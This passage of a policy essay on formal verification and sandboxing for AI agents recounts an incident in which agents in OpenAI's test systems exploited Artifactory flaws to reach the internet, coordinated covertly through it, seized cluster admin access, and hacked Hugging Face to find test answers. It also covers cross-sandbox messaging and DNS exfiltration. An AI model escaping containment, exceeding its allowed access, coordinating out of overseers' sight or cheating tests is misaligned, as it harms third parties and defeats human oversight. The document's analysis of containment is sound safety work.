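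Two layers that enforce the same specification share its gaps. If the specification allows a $900 payment on a forged invoice, both layers will allow it. An agent that gets past the first layer can also keep trying to get past the second until somebody notices. A second layer is therefore much more useful if a breach of the first automatically stops the run.

### Matthew Green on whether sandboxing suffices

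*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes a case from which OpenAI learned in 2026 how much this matters. Matthew Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who says he tries to stay out of AI research and is mostly assessing other people's arguments.

Around April, agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems started looking for a way onto the internet. They were allowed to connect only to Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages. By late May they had reached the internet through a series of previously unknown flaws in it. They also used Artifactory as a message board to divide up work. Later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a test they were taking.

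An OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the message board in late May, but OpenAI did not act until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI then rebuilt the machine without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* adds that Hugging Face had already spotted and stopped the break-in, and that OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own tests.

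Even a correct proof that the agents could connect only to Artifactory wouldn't have prevented any of this, because they got out through that connection. The testers would have needed a proof about Artifactory itself, or a design without it, such as a read-only disk with the packages the agents needed. Green also mentions a later case in which an agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. Testers can easily overlook a service like this when they list an agent's connections.

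The security researcher Thomas Ptacek blamed OpenAI's sandbox for the escape. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Ptacek thought that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could escape this way and hack into most networks. He wrote that the escape was surprising "only because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". If he is right, better engineering would solve much of the problem, and formal verification is one way to improve the engineering.

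According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers who investigated the incident think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar ones as agents improve. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan report that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as an alignment failure, meaning that the agents weren't pursuing the goals their developers intended. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities.

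Green also raises a point that affects what a proof about a sandbox should cover. Agents in separately isolated sandboxes found they could leave each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, which changed what the other agents did. Green compares this to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Personal AI assistants that read each other's emails and shared documents would have everything a worm needs to spread.

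In an experiment, the testers can usually remove the shared store or make it read-only, and a proof like seL4's confidentiality theorem could show that nothing passes from one sandbox to another. They can't do this if they want to see how agents work together, because the agents then have to read each other's messages. Whether a message is a harmless question or an instruction to attack depends on its meaning. So a verified sandbox may be enough for the bookkeeper, which works alone, but not for a large group of agents that talk to each other and to people.

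### How specialists rank formal verification

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop. "Formal verification of security properties" came ninth in their ranking of priorities by importance. They describe it as building provable mechanisms that prevent specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission.

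Permission frameworks, which determine what an AI agent may do, came third. They overlap with formal verification because tools such as the Cedar policy language already let developers prove facts about permissions. Formal verification is not among the six priorities that ranked highest for cost-effectiveness, which include standards for testing AI systems by attacking them and plans for responding to incidents.

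The ranking shows what a small group of people considered worth working on, not whether they thought it would succeed. One author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendation on formal verification could expand that company's market. RAND, the research institute that reviewed the paper, gave this disclosure to its independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

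### Cost and competition

The classic objection is that formal verification costs too much. Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof that a drone can't crash or cause harm would be worth a lot of money even if nobody worried about AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, we should therefore be able to think of several examples, and we can't.

Omohundro replied that people can already verify systems against a specified class of attackers, but usually attempt it only when the stakes are high because it takes so much work. He said AI would soon make it much easier. For software, this has largely come true. Anthropic now says that verification no longer takes years of expert effort. For drones, Dickson's argument still has force, because making proofs easier doesn't provide a better model of the weather or of people on the ground.

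*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further and argues that verification now saves money. When AI systems write code much faster than people can review it, developers need a proof checker to use the code at all. The argument is plausible for projects that already rely on AI-written code, although the paper's evidence comes largely from its author's own project.

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a test of whether AI-assisted verification also works on code that is already in wide use. With funding from RAND, Galois and Math, Inc. are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux that set up encrypted connections, in much less time than people would need without AI. Even if they succeeded completely, they would have verified only a tiny part of Linux.

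For a small experiment, the proof may be the cheapest part. The AI models in Moon and Varshney's project used at most 3.4 million tokens per run. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, that is $68, less than the cost of an hour of a specialist's time. Most of the remaining cost is for human work, such as reviewing the specification, attacking the sandbox and checking the configuration. A careful tester would have to do most of this work even without a proof.

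Competition is harder to deal with, because a company that waits for a proof may fall behind one that doesn't. A verified system may also be less convenient to use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres that use formal methods for their most critical components. It says developers could build them today with proven technology, but their limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

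Companies are giving their agents more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give its model Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. As agents become able to do the work of a whole team, companies also lose more by not using them.

A simple calculation shows when a company has a reason to pay. Suppose a proof and its audit cost $200,000, including the delay, and lower the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1.5%. This is worth the money if an incident would cost more than

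$$\frac{\$200{,}000}{0.03-0.015} \;\approx\; \$13.3 \text{ million}.$$

But much of the damage may fall on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the company would bear only a tenth of the cost, it has a financial reason to pay for the proof only when the total damage would exceed about $133 million. For incidents that cost between $13.3 million and $133 million, the proof would be worth paying for to society but not to the company. This is the usual economic argument for a legal requirement or for making companies pay for the damage they cause. A requirement for every company would also reduce the disadvantage of waiting.

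### What laws and companies require

The main rules for AI developers require tests, plans and reports. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It requires developers to evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. It doesn't require formal proof. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, but lets them choose their own methods.

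The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for safety case reviews before some launches and some large internal deployments. A safety case can contain a formal proof, but a developer can also support it with tests and expert judgement. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an essay in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set a similar standard. He called for contained systems with "limits we can test", which is a weaker demand than proven limits.

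In practice, outsiders have to trust AI companies a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen a US executive order on AI, calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

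A machine-checked proof would be unusually good evidence of this kind, because a regulator can run the proof checker without trusting the company that supplied the proof. But a company could easily satisfy a law that required only "a formal proof" by supplying a vacuous one, so the law would also have to specify who approves the theorem and require the company to list the proof's assumptions. The regulator also needs access to the company's machines to check whether the network is really blocked, or whether the simulated bank is in fact simulated.
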